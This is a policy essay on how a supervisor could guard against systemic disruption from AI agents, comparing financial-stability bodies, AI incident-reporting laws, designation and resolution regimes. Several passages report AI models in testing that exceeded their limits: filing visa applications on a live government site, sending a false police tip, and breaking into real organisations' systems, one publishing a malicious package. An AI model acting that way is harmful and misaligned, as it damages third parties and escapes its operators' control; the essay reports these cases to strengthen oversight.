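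Their more useful suggestion for a drafter is to separate two decisions that the AI Act combines. Legislators can first define the risk by its effects, then choose which firms must address it. For example, they might exempt small developers to spare them the cost, without claiming that those developers' models are harmless.

### Choices for the drafter

Drafters must first decide whether the mandate should protect firms or functions. FSOC can place a company under closer supervision because its distress could threaten the financial system. This makes sense for banks, because their collapse often causes the damage. But an AI developer could go bankrupt without much harm if its customers could switch quickly, while a profitable developer could cause chaos with a faulty update. A mandate to keep functions such as payments or medicine supplies running would suit both cases better. In a democracy,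 the legislature should decide which functions to include.

The scope of the mandate also depends on what the supervisor oversees. A supervisor that covered only models would miss the drug shortage, and one that covered only agent platforms would miss agents that firms run on their own computers. Covering every agent would bring in millions of trivial ones. The electricity law covers all users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid but leaves out local distribution. A similar rule could cover anyone whose agents can affect an essential function at other firms, whether they built the model or only use it.

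A severity threshold keeps a supervisor away from small problems, but a high threshold may stop it from investigating early signs of a large problem. The Dodd-Frank Act addresses this with different thresholds for different powers. FSOC can designate a company that "could pose a threat" to financial stability, a test it proposed tightening in 2026. Section 121 reserves stronger measures for a "grave threat". A supervisor for AI agents could likewise be allowed to ask questions on little evidence but need much more to give orders.

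Legislators will also face pressure to add a growth or innovation objective. The ESRB's mission includes the financial sector's contribution to economic growth, FSOC's duties mention competitiveness, and the AI Act's purpose includes supporting innovation. Without such an objective, a supervisor could eliminate the risk from agents by banning them. But a firm bears the costs of an order immediately, while nobody sees the outage it prevented, so giving growth equal weight with stability would give firms an easy argument against almost any intervention.

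The ESRB's wording avoids some of this conflict by presenting growth as a result of stability. The AI Act puts innovation and a high level of protection in one sentence without ranking them. Ranking them would help a court and the supervisor's own staff decide hard cases. Competition needs separate attention, because a safety rule that only the two largest developers can afford to follow would make every firm depend on those two. Under the electricity law, FERC gives weight to the standards organisation's technical expertise but must judge for itself how a standard affects competition.

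### A specimen clause

The clause below is the author's own draft. It is not part of any existing or proposed law.

> 1. The Supervisor's main objective is to prevent and limit systemic disruption.
> 2. "Systemic disruption" means that an essential function stops or seriously deteriorates at several firms because AI agents interact, or because the firms' agents depend on the same model, platform, tool or data source.
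> 3. Paragraph 2 applies even if every agent worked as intended and every firm obeyed the law. It covers agents in testing as well as in use.
> 4. The Schedule lists the essential functions and sets, for each one, how many people a disruption must affect, and for how long, to be severe.
> 5. The Supervisor may require information about any credible source of systemic disruption. It may give orders only to prevent or end severe systemic disruption.
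> 6. If several measures would achieve the main objective equally well, the Supervisor must choose the one that least restricts innovation and competition.

Suppose 60 banks use agents on the same model to approve payments. The model fails for nine hours, and four million customers cannot pay their bills. If the Schedule sets the threshold for payments at one million people for four hours, the clause covers this outage, so the supervisor may give orders. A one-day failure of the 1,000 invoice-paying agents from the earlier example might affect too few people to meet the threshold. The supervisor could then demand information from the firms and the developer, but could not give them orders.

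Suppose one insurer's agent sends two million medical records to the wrong recipients. For many of those patients this is worse than a late bill, but the clause leaves the case to the data protection regulator because no essential function has stopped and no shared dependence caused the leak. If the fault lay in a tool that hospitals' agents also used, and the fault could stop hospitals from treating patients, the supervisor could investigate the tool.

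Using the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" could produce the opposite results. The leak would probably qualify, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The payments outage might not. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and the banks were working again after nine hours. The outage would therefore have to meet another part of the definition, such as serious harm to someone's health or property.

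The clause would not cover a single agent that disabled a power station on its own, because the case would involve no interaction between agents and no shared dependence. Energy and cybersecurity authorities would be responsible for it. Extending the clause to cover it would turn the supervisor into a general regulator of dangerous AI.

### The objection that nobody can measure stability

A year without a crisis may result from good supervision or luck. Sceptics can therefore argue that a stability mandate is either empty, because nobody can prove the supervisor failed, or unlimited, because almost anything might one day threaten stability.

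Experience with the DSA gives this objection some support. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2025) observes that the Act's broad and ambiguous categories could cover a huge range of policy issues. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) finds the opposite weakness in the first official report on the risks. It says the European Board responsible mostly summarised public information, disclaimed any judgement on whether platforms complied, and failed to identify good practices. The missing definition may not be the only cause, since a more determined board could have examined the platforms' work anyway.

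Some specialists would still leave the term open. At a discussion that the DSA Observatory describes in *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework*, many participants preferred a broad interpretation to fixed benchmarks, so that the law could adapt. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* proposes that civil society help refine the standards over time, and warns public authorities against defining them, out of concern for freedom of expression. That concern applies much less to limits on how long a payment system may be down, so legislators can safely put numbers in the Schedule.

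Financial authorities monitor stability without having a single measure of it. The ESRB, for example, must develop a "risk dashboard", a set of quantitative and qualitative indicators for identifying and measuring systemic risk. A dashboard for AI agents could apply the FSB's indicators of concentration and replaceability to each essential function, and also track how often agents at different firms fail together. If one model ran the agents behind 70% of card payments and replacing it took two days, the dashboard would show the danger before anything went wrong, but not how likely the model was to fail.

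US law also requires each voting member of FSOC to give Congress a signed judgement with every annual report. The member must either state that the Council, the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or explain what more they should do. A member can easily sign the reassuring version every year, but if a crisis followed, Congress would know who had signed it and could ask why.

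Electricity grids offer a stricter approach. Operating a grid reliably means keeping equipment within thermal, voltage and stability limits, and engineers can check whether it is within them without waiting for a blackout. AI agents have no equivalent physical limits, but a supervisor could test whether each essential function keeps running when firms switch off its most widely used model for eight hours. Repeated failures would give legislators evidence that the supervisor was not doing its job. The test would not detect the drug-ordering loop, in which no model fails, so the supervisor would also have to simulate how agents from different firms respond to one another.

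## Collecting and analysing information

A dashboard for AI agents would need facts that thousands of firms hold separately. To turn these facts into a warning, a supervisor needs the legal power to ask for them, a common format that makes the answers comparable, a secure place to combine them, analysts to interpret them, and a way to alert someone who can act.

The United States tried to build this whole chain for finance in the Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury that works mainly for FSOC. The OFR eventually obtained data that regulators had never had, but it has since lost most of its staff.

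### What the Office of Financial Research can demand

During the 2008 crisis, senior officials discovered how little they knew about the financial system outside the closely regulated banks. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* gives that as the reason Congress created the Office in 2010. The Office can make firms hand over data, but it cannot tell them how to do business.

The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* says the Office of Financial Research may require reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market or activity it takes part in, threatens US financial stability. The Office must first coordinate with the company's regulator and use that regulator's data whenever possible. If the company refuses, the director can issue a subpoena, but the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*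 requires the director to state in writing that the Office needs the data for its work and has coordinated with the regulator. A court can then order the company to comply and punish a refusal as contempt.

The ESRB has to get data through other authorities. It first asks the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities, usually for totals that do not identify individual firms, and turns to national authorities if those three cannot help. The FSB depends on what its members choose to share. Both arrangements work only if some authority already has the data, so neither could be used to find out which model a firm's agents use if no sector regulator records it.

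An agent supervisor would therefore need a power more like OFR's to compel information from developers, agent platforms, the firms that use agents and the contractors that test them. OFR could ask a bank about its agents but could not compel the developer to answer, because the developer is not a financial company. The EU's AI Office can already request information from developers of general-purpose models.

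### Identifiers and repo data

Databases are hard to combine if each records the same firm under a different name. One of the Office's first projects was an international system of legal entity identifiers, which are unique codes for firms. Carrier Management (2013) quotes an economist who had campaigned for the Office and believed that the system probably would not have happened without the Office. By 2025 issuers had assigned nearly 3.1 million codes, up from under 2 million in 2021, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Standards like this depend on regulators to adopt them. Regulators wrote the Office's data standards into rules seven times in 2024 but not at all in 2025, which the Office attributes to the administration's deregulatory policy.

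AI agents need identifiers too. Three firms may use the same model, but one may record the developer's name for it, another may record the cloud service that resells it, and the third may know only the name of the accounting product it bought. If all three firms' agents fail on the same morning, a computer will treat the suppliers as unrelated. If each model version had a code that resellers had to pass on to their customers, the failures could be traced to the same model.

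The Office's other main achievement is collecting data on repo, a form of short-term borrowing in which one party sells securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. According to Brookings, it began in 2019 with trades that pass through a central clearing house, and in 2022 it began a second collection on trades that do not. It made the second collection permanent through a rule in 2024. The Office of Financial Research reports that this added more than $5 trillion of repo to the $7 trillion that regulators could already observe, which means they had been unable to see about two-fifths of the market.

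The Office had held its legal powers for about 15 years by then. Legislators could shorten the wait for data on AI agents by writing the first data collection and its start date into the supervisor's founding law.

The analysts used such data both to raise concerns and to temper them. In *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, Feldberg credits his former colleagues at the Office with early warnings about hedge funds' bets on the gap between the prices of Treasury bonds and Treasury futures. After markets seized up in March 2020, the Office's researchers concluded that those bets had not been the biggest cause.

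### How the Office lost its analysts

The table shows the Office's budget for US financial years, which end in September. Posts are full-time equivalents, so someone who left partway through a year counts as a fraction of a post.

| Year | Posts | Total spending ($m) | Pay and benefits ($m) | Everything else ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 162 | 119.1 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| 2025 | 189 | 100.5 | 57.7 | 42.8 |
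| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | 85.5 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | 62.0 | 23.9 | 38.1 |

Nearly all of the fall in 2027 comes from the end of one-off costs such as severance pay, not from further staff cuts. Those came earlier, and *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that the Office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 by the end of September. Between 2025 and 2027, spending on staff falls by 59%, but spending on everything else falls by only 11%. The Office will therefore keep most of its budget for technology, data and outside services but have far fewer people to use them.

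In 2023 the Office of Financial Research opened a shared online workspace where analysts from the member agencies of the Financial Stability Oversight Council could study the same data together. The Office has since shut the workspace down and cut data purchases, partnerships and contractors to the minimum the law requires, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026*.

The Treasury gives efficiency as its reason. It plans to provide some support services centrally, and the Office says that AI tools have freed its staff for more valuable work. Republicans in Congress argue that the Office duplicates the work of other agencies. They tried to remove its funding in 2025, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not be part of the budget bill.

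More than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, replied in an open letter that closing or shrinking the Office would weaken the country's ability to keep its financial system stable. In Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*, an employee says the Office's work supports other agencies' work without repeating it. This is true of the repo data, an important case, because no regulator had that data before. But some of the Office's other work overlaps with that of the Federal Reserve, which publishes its own financial stability reports twice a year.

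The Office's performance measures do little to settle the dispute. In 2025 it answered all of the Council's research requests on time and updated 99% of its public monitors, but an office with too few analysts could do the same for years and still miss the next crisis.

Fees on the largest banks fund the Office, so cutting its budget does not reduce the government's deficit. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations once complained that this funding left Congress unable to control the Office through its budget. But the fees did not protect the Office from the Treasury Secretary, who sets them with the Council's approval and is the director's superior. The law also lets the director testify to Congress without clearing the testimony with anyone first. But the Office has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022, and an acting head has less job security and so less reason to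 use that freedom.

### Who must report AI incidents

Three laws require AI developers to report some incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
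| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's law counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury. State officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

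Reporting thresholds for single incidents can also hide systemic failures. If one fault stops 1,000 firms from paying invoices for a day, each firm has had a minor problem and none has a serious incident to report. Incident reports also leave out how many agents were running. Suppose that 9,000 agents run on model A and 1,000 on model B, and that 30 reports in a month name A and 10 name B. Model A has more reports, but model B has the higher rate, with one incident for every 100 agents compared with one for every 300 on A. A supervisor would need regular returns from firms that use agents in essential functions, including for the days when nothing went wrong.

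In October 2026 the White House began asking for reports as well. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just created, said that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

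The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building the reporting system but discussed no new laws or rules. Two days later, its chair, Jay Clayton, said in an interview that mandatory reporting was still only under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company's lawyer could therefore reasonably doubt that the company had a duty to report.

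A common format has made more progress. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the new definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These categories fit the Hugging Face attack, but they would not cover an outage or the drug-ordering loop described earlier, in which every agent did as its owner asked.

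Companies can share their reports with the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is less clear who would analyse them. NIST's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about a sixth of OFR's budget after the cuts. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

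Reporting deadlines also do not speed up detection. In July, an Anthropic model in testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit that ran from discovery could have shortened that delay by only a few days.

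### Four developers and one contractor

Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, tests the hacking ability of AI models by having them attack fictional companies. In 2026 a configuration error left its test systems connected to the internet, and models from four developers entered real organisations' systems. These cases are separate from the Hugging Face attack.

| Developer | What its model did | When the public learned |
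|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered three organisations' systems, and in one case published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target | By 7 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | First week of August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or publicly available passwords | 18 September |

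Irregular told the developers in late July, but the public found out over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). By early August, reporters knew that the first three developers shared a contractor, but not whether there were more. Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked the company on 7 August, and it declined to answer. Google already knew about its own case. It saw no need to go public because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

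If all four developers had reported to one authority in late July, on a form with a field for who ran the test, an analyst could have found the link the same day. A report from Irregular would have been even better, since only Irregular knew all its clients. None of the three laws imposes any duty on testing contractors, and California's threshold would probably have excluded all four cases. A supervisor with subpoena power could have made Irregular answer the question it would not answer for a reporter.

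Recognising that the four cases are linked changes the remedy. Constantin observes that four developers losing control of four models would be a matter of what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a matter of managing suppliers. A supervisor who saw four separate cases might have ordered the developers to strengthen their safeguards, but one who saw the link would have started with Irregular's network and warned its other clients.

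The models' behaviour still matters, and the shared fault offered a rare chance to compare it. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company. Anthropic said its model went to "extensive lengths" in the case of the malicious package. With all four sets of logs, analysts could check whether the models had faced similar tasks before concluding that one was more cautious than another. They could also check whether the website OpenAI's model compromised belonged to one of the companies Gemini entered, since in both cases a fictional target shared its name with a real one.

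These tests also show why reports should record the facts before classifying an event. Irregular had instructed the models to hack, and the models had been told they were offline. One developer might call the result a control incident and another a contractor's mistake, so a search for one term would miss cases filed under the other.

### Candour, trade secrets and the risk of a leak

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer warns that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. In November, members of the White House task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. That may bring in more reports, but it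 could also leave victims or regulators with no remedy. A narrower rule would bar using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but keep the company liable for harm that can be proved with other evidence.

The law that created the OFR offers a model for protecting trade secrets. It bars the Office from publishing confidential data. Agencies that receive the Office's data must protect it at least as well as the Office does, and they need the Council's permission to share it. Critics accused the Office of exposing firms' data to privacy and cyber risks, although Kutler notes that the Office has never had a data breach.

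A store of data about AI agents would be a more tempting target. An attacker could learn from it which model handles most card payments and which of its flaws nobody has fixed. The supervisor can reduce that danger by collecting less. To detect the small correlation in the invoice example, analysts need only the date, whether and for how long the agent failed, the model version and the supplier. For 1,000 firms, that comes to 365,000 short records a year, with no customer data and none of the agents' text. Firms could keep the detailed logs themselves, in a form they cannot alter unnoticed, and hand them over when a pattern appears.

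Analysts could not find the drug-ordering loop from those five facts, because none of its agents fails. They would need to know what each agent ordered and at what price, which is commercial information that competing firms have good reason to guard.

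## Designating firms for closer supervision

Designation is a formal decision that places a named firm or service under closer supervision because its failure would harm the wider system. Legislators set the test and the duties, and an authority later decides which firms meet the test. Because the decision singles out one firm and costs it money, the law usually lets the firm respond before the decision is made and challenge it in court afterwards.

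### How FSOC designates a company

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) place a nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The Council's proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would largely keep the current two-stage review. In the first stage, staff study public information and data from regulators. The company may submit evidence, and it gets at least 60 days' notice before the Council votes on whether to continue. In the second stage, the Council requests confidential information from the company, usually through the Office of Financial Research, and may then vote to propose designating it.

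The company has 30 days to request a hearing, which takes place in private. The Council must normally hold it within another 30 days and decide within 60 days after that. If a second vote makes the designation final, the company has 30 days to sue. The judge can review only whether the Council acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, for example by ignoring an important issue or failing to explain itself, and cannot decide afresh whether the company is dangerous.

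Both votes need the two-thirds majority described earlier, or seven of the ten voting members. The Secretary and six others can designate a company over three objections, but the other nine members cannot do so if the Secretary objects. If one seat is vacant, only six votes are needed. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) lists nine voting members at the Council's July meeting, with no insurance expert. Six votes would have been enough that day if the expert's seat was vacant, but seven would still have been needed if the expert was merely absent.

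Once the Council designates a company, the Federal Reserve sets standards for the company's capital, liquidity and risk management, and the company must plan for its own orderly failure. The Council reviews the designation every year and must rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal test. The company can ask for an earlier review if its circumstances change drastically.

### The four companies and the MetLife ruling

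The Council has used this power on four companies, and none of the designations remains.

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council rescinded it |
| GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | The Council rescinded it |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council rescinded it |
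| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court struck it down |

GE Capital sold businesses until it had less than half the assets it held when the Council designated it. AIG had also shrunk. Prudential had not shrunk in the same way, and in ending its designation the Council relied more on a new analysis of what would happen if the company got into trouble. Designation can therefore push a company to become less dangerous, but it can also end because the authority's members have changed their minds.

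MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer found three faults in the Council's decision. The Council's 2012 guidance said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, without admitting it had changed its approach. It also listed firms with money at stake in MetLife but did not properly estimate how much they would lose. Finally, it refused to consider what designation would cost the company, although Collyer held that the law required it to.

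MetLife is the last company the Council designated. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, the Council stopped defending that designation in 2018. Because the government dropped its appeal, no higher court decided whether the Council must weigh costs.

An agent supervisor could face similar lawsuits. Nobody has enough experience with agent platforms to estimate reliably how likely one is to fail, so a platform could argue, as MetLife did, that the supervisor had designated it without making that estimate. Legislators could prevent this by basing the test for designation on the consequences of a failure. They could also state whether the supervisor must weigh the cost of designation, so that a judge doesn't have to infer this.

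### The proposal to make designation a last resort

In 2019 the Council issued guidance that made designation a last resort. Its ten voting members unanimously removed that restriction in November 2023 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023). In March 2026 a Council with different members voted unanimously to propose restoring it. A company's risk of designation can thus change substantially after an election, even if neither its business nor the law has changed.

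Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would first look for risky products or practices across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a single company only if that failed or could not work. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects this approach to reduce the threat of designation but says it may increase regulators' scrutiny of whole markets.

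The proposal would also make it harder to designate a company once a review began:

- The company would have to threaten "severe damage" to the US economy. The 2023 framework asks whether events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
- The Council would assess how likely the company was to get into financial distress, although it would not have to find distress reasonably likely.
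- The expected benefits of designation would have to justify its expected costs.
- The company or its regulators would get an "off-ramp", a list of steps that could remove the threat, and the Council would generally expect them to finish within 180 days.

The cost-benefit test is hard to apply because the Federal Reserve writes a company's detailed requirements after the designation, so the Council cannot know their cost when it votes. For companies that resemble banks, the Council proposes to base its estimate on the cost of the rules for banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. No similar group of supervised firms exists for agent platforms, so a platform and its supervisor could produce very different estimates, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

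Designation can also be slow. If a company used all 180 days of the off-ramp without removing the threat, and the Council then took the full 120 days for the hearing and decision, designation would take 300 days on top of the second-stage review. The Federal Register notice acknowledges that starting with activities and analysing costs may delay action in cases where designation would have worked better. The Council believes that avoiding unnecessary designations is worth that risk.

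Comments closed on 14 May. In July the Council was still working to finalise the guidance, and according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), it voted only on its budget and minutes at the 29 September meeting. The Council does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) therefore seems to remain in force, though the Council wants to replace it and so is unlikely to use it much.

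### The FSB's list of global banks

Every year the FSB publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It consults national authorities and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The 2026 list, published on 25 November, has the same 29 banks as the year before. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) explains that each bank falls into one of five categories, which require extra capital of between 1% and 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Listed banks must also hold debt that can absorb losses if they fail, and prepare plans for a crisis.

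The top category is deliberately empty. JPMorgan Chase, alone in the category below at 2.5%, can therefore see that it would need still more capital if it became more systemically important. An agent supervisor could use the same method, for example by requiring more backup capacity from a platform as more essential functions came to depend on it. The platform could then predict what further growth would require, which it could not do if the supervisor decided only whether to designate it.

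The FSB has no power to impose any of this. BNP Paribas moved up a category in 2026, and Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports that the French banking authority notified the bank of its 2% buffer. Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve sets the buffers for US banks. National authorities can also be stricter. When a bank moves down a category, as Japan's MUFG did in 2026, its national authority can delay the reduction in its buffer.

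The ESRB cannot designate a bank or any other company. National authorities in the EU decide which banks are important to their own financial systems, and the ESRB comments on some of the resulting capital requirements.

### Critical technology suppliers

Two newer laws apply designation to companies that supply technology to the financial sector. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three EU financial authorities use these registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on and could not easily replace. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide whether to designate it. Suppliers that are not designated can ask to be.

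The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although banks can use some of their models through the listed cloud companies.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and make recommendations. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why not. DORA therefore already applies "comply or explain" directly to private companies.

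If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover could pay up to €1 million a day. These fines do not apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation, but the authorities can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can make financial firms suspend their use of the service. That threat is less credible when no bank can replace the supplier, because suspension could cause the disruption that the law aims to prevent.

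In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the financial regulators and gives the supplier a chance to object. After designation, the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can make rules for the supplier, investigate it and give it binding directions. The supplier must test its resilience and report serious incidents.

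The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any firms, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. The UK regime gives its regulators stronger powers than DORA does, but they cannot use them on a supplier until the Treasury designates it.

### The AI Act's designation of models

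Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. But the Commission should learn of most such models from their developers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

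Six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. Until then the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents.

The criteria for designation also include a model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This may let the Commission consider how many firms depend on a model, although the definition of systemic risk discussed earlier still refers to the model's capabilities. The duties apply to the company that provides the model, so a platform that runs 50,000 agents on other companies' models would have no duties under this part of the Act.

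### Which powers could reach an agent platform

| Route | Who decides | Could it cover an agent platform today? |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC, section 113 | Two-thirds of voting members, including the Treasury Secretary | Only if at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets comes from financial activities |
| FSB list | FSB, with the Basel Committee and national authorities | No, it covers only banks |
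| DORA | The three EU financial authorities | Yes, if enough financial firms depend on it |
| UK regime | The Treasury | Yes, if its failure could threaten the UK financial system |
| AI Act | European Commission | Only through a model that the platform's owner provides |

DORA is the most useful of these today because it covers digital services broadly and its overseers have already begun work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell tools for building and running agents, so the overseers could ask how those tools would fail and which banks would lose service. They could also study the example of 60 banks whose payment agents stop together. But they would have no reason under DORA to designate a platform that mainly served hospitals, even if many patients depended on it.

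FSOC can also use a different part of the Dodd-Frank Act to designate important systems for transferring or settling payments. A platform whose agents settled payments between banks might qualify, but one whose agents only told a bank when to pay probably would not.

### Whether to regulate firms or activities

In ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to start with practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms". The best argument for this approach is that designation can move a risk without reducing it. Suppose one agent platform has 70% of the market and its rival has 30%. If the supervisor requires backup systems only from the larger platform, that platform may raise its prices to pay for them. If enough customers then switch to the rival, most agents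 end up on a platform that isn't required to have backup systems. Applying the rule to both platforms would avoid this.

Two of the Council's members raised further objections in American Banker. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that predicting which companies' distress would harm the system is so difficult that designation means "picking winners and losers". He also doubted that rules designed for large banks would suit other businesses. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, wants Congress to abolish the power to designate firms. Hill's doubt about bank rules applies strongly to agent platforms, since extra capital would not keep a customer's agents running. But that doubt concerns the duties that follow designation in finance, and legislators could choose different duties for agent platforms.

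The best argument for designation is that a rule for an activity needs a regulator with authority over everyone who carries it out. The 1,000 firms with invoice-paying agents may include factories, shops and clinics, and no single agency supervises how all of them pay invoices. If they share a platform, one order to the platform could protect them all. The Council accepted a similar point in its 2019 guidance, which said it might designate a company in rare cases, such as when an activity falls outside regulators' authority. Such cases would be common among agent platforms, so "activities first" makes less sense for them than for banks.

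Designation would do little about the drug-ordering loop described earlier, because making any one developer safer would not stop the agents from driving up orders. A limit on how quickly purchasing agents can increase orders during a shortage would help if it applied to every hospital. An agent supervisor would therefore need both to designate platforms and models that many firms cannot replace and to set rules for how agents interact across firms.

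## Emergency powers over failing AI agent platforms

Designation prepares a firm for an emergency, but somebody must also have the power to act when one occurs. Two kinds of emergency can arise on an agent platform. In the first, agents are doing harm and somebody has to stop them. In the second, the provider fails, perhaps because it runs out of money, and its customers need the service to continue. Solving the first can cause the second, because a supervisor that switches off a platform to stop faulty payments also stops the correct ones.

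Financial authorities have long experience with the second problem. Their answer is resolution, which means handling a firm's failure in an orderly way, without interrupting the services that others depend on.

### How authorities resolve a failing bank

The FSB set the international standard for resolution in *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2011). Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act applies similar ideas to large US financial companies, such as the parent companies of banks. The process has five steps:

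1. **Planning.** The largest companies write "living wills", which explain how they could fail without disrupting the financial system. The Key Attributes also ask authorities to prepare their own plans and remove obstacles in advance.
2. **Trigger.** The authorities can act when a company is in danger of default, before its money has run out. Under Title II they must also find that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private rescue is available.
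3. **Consent.** For most companies, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must recommend the takeover. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision, and the takeover goes ahead if the court does not rule in time.
4. **Transfer.** The FDIC takes control. It can sell the business or move the critical parts to a temporary "bridge" company, and leave the rest behind to be wound up.
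5. **Losses.** Shareholders lose their money first, followed by creditors. If that is not enough, the FDIC charges other large financial companies. The Act does not allow taxpayers to bear a loss.

Regulators can sell a failing bank overnight, as they did with Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. Customers were withdrawing money faster than the bank could replace it, and on the evening of 6 June the European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The EU's Single Resolution Board then wiped out the shareholders and about €2 billion of bonds, and sold the bank to Santander for €1. The European Commission approved the scheme early on 7 June, and the branches opened as usual that morning.

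The authorities departed from their plan, which favoured converting debt into shares. That would have restored the bank's capital but not replaced the cash it was losing. The overnight sale was possible because Popular had already been looking for a buyer, so Santander had had a chance to examine its accounts.

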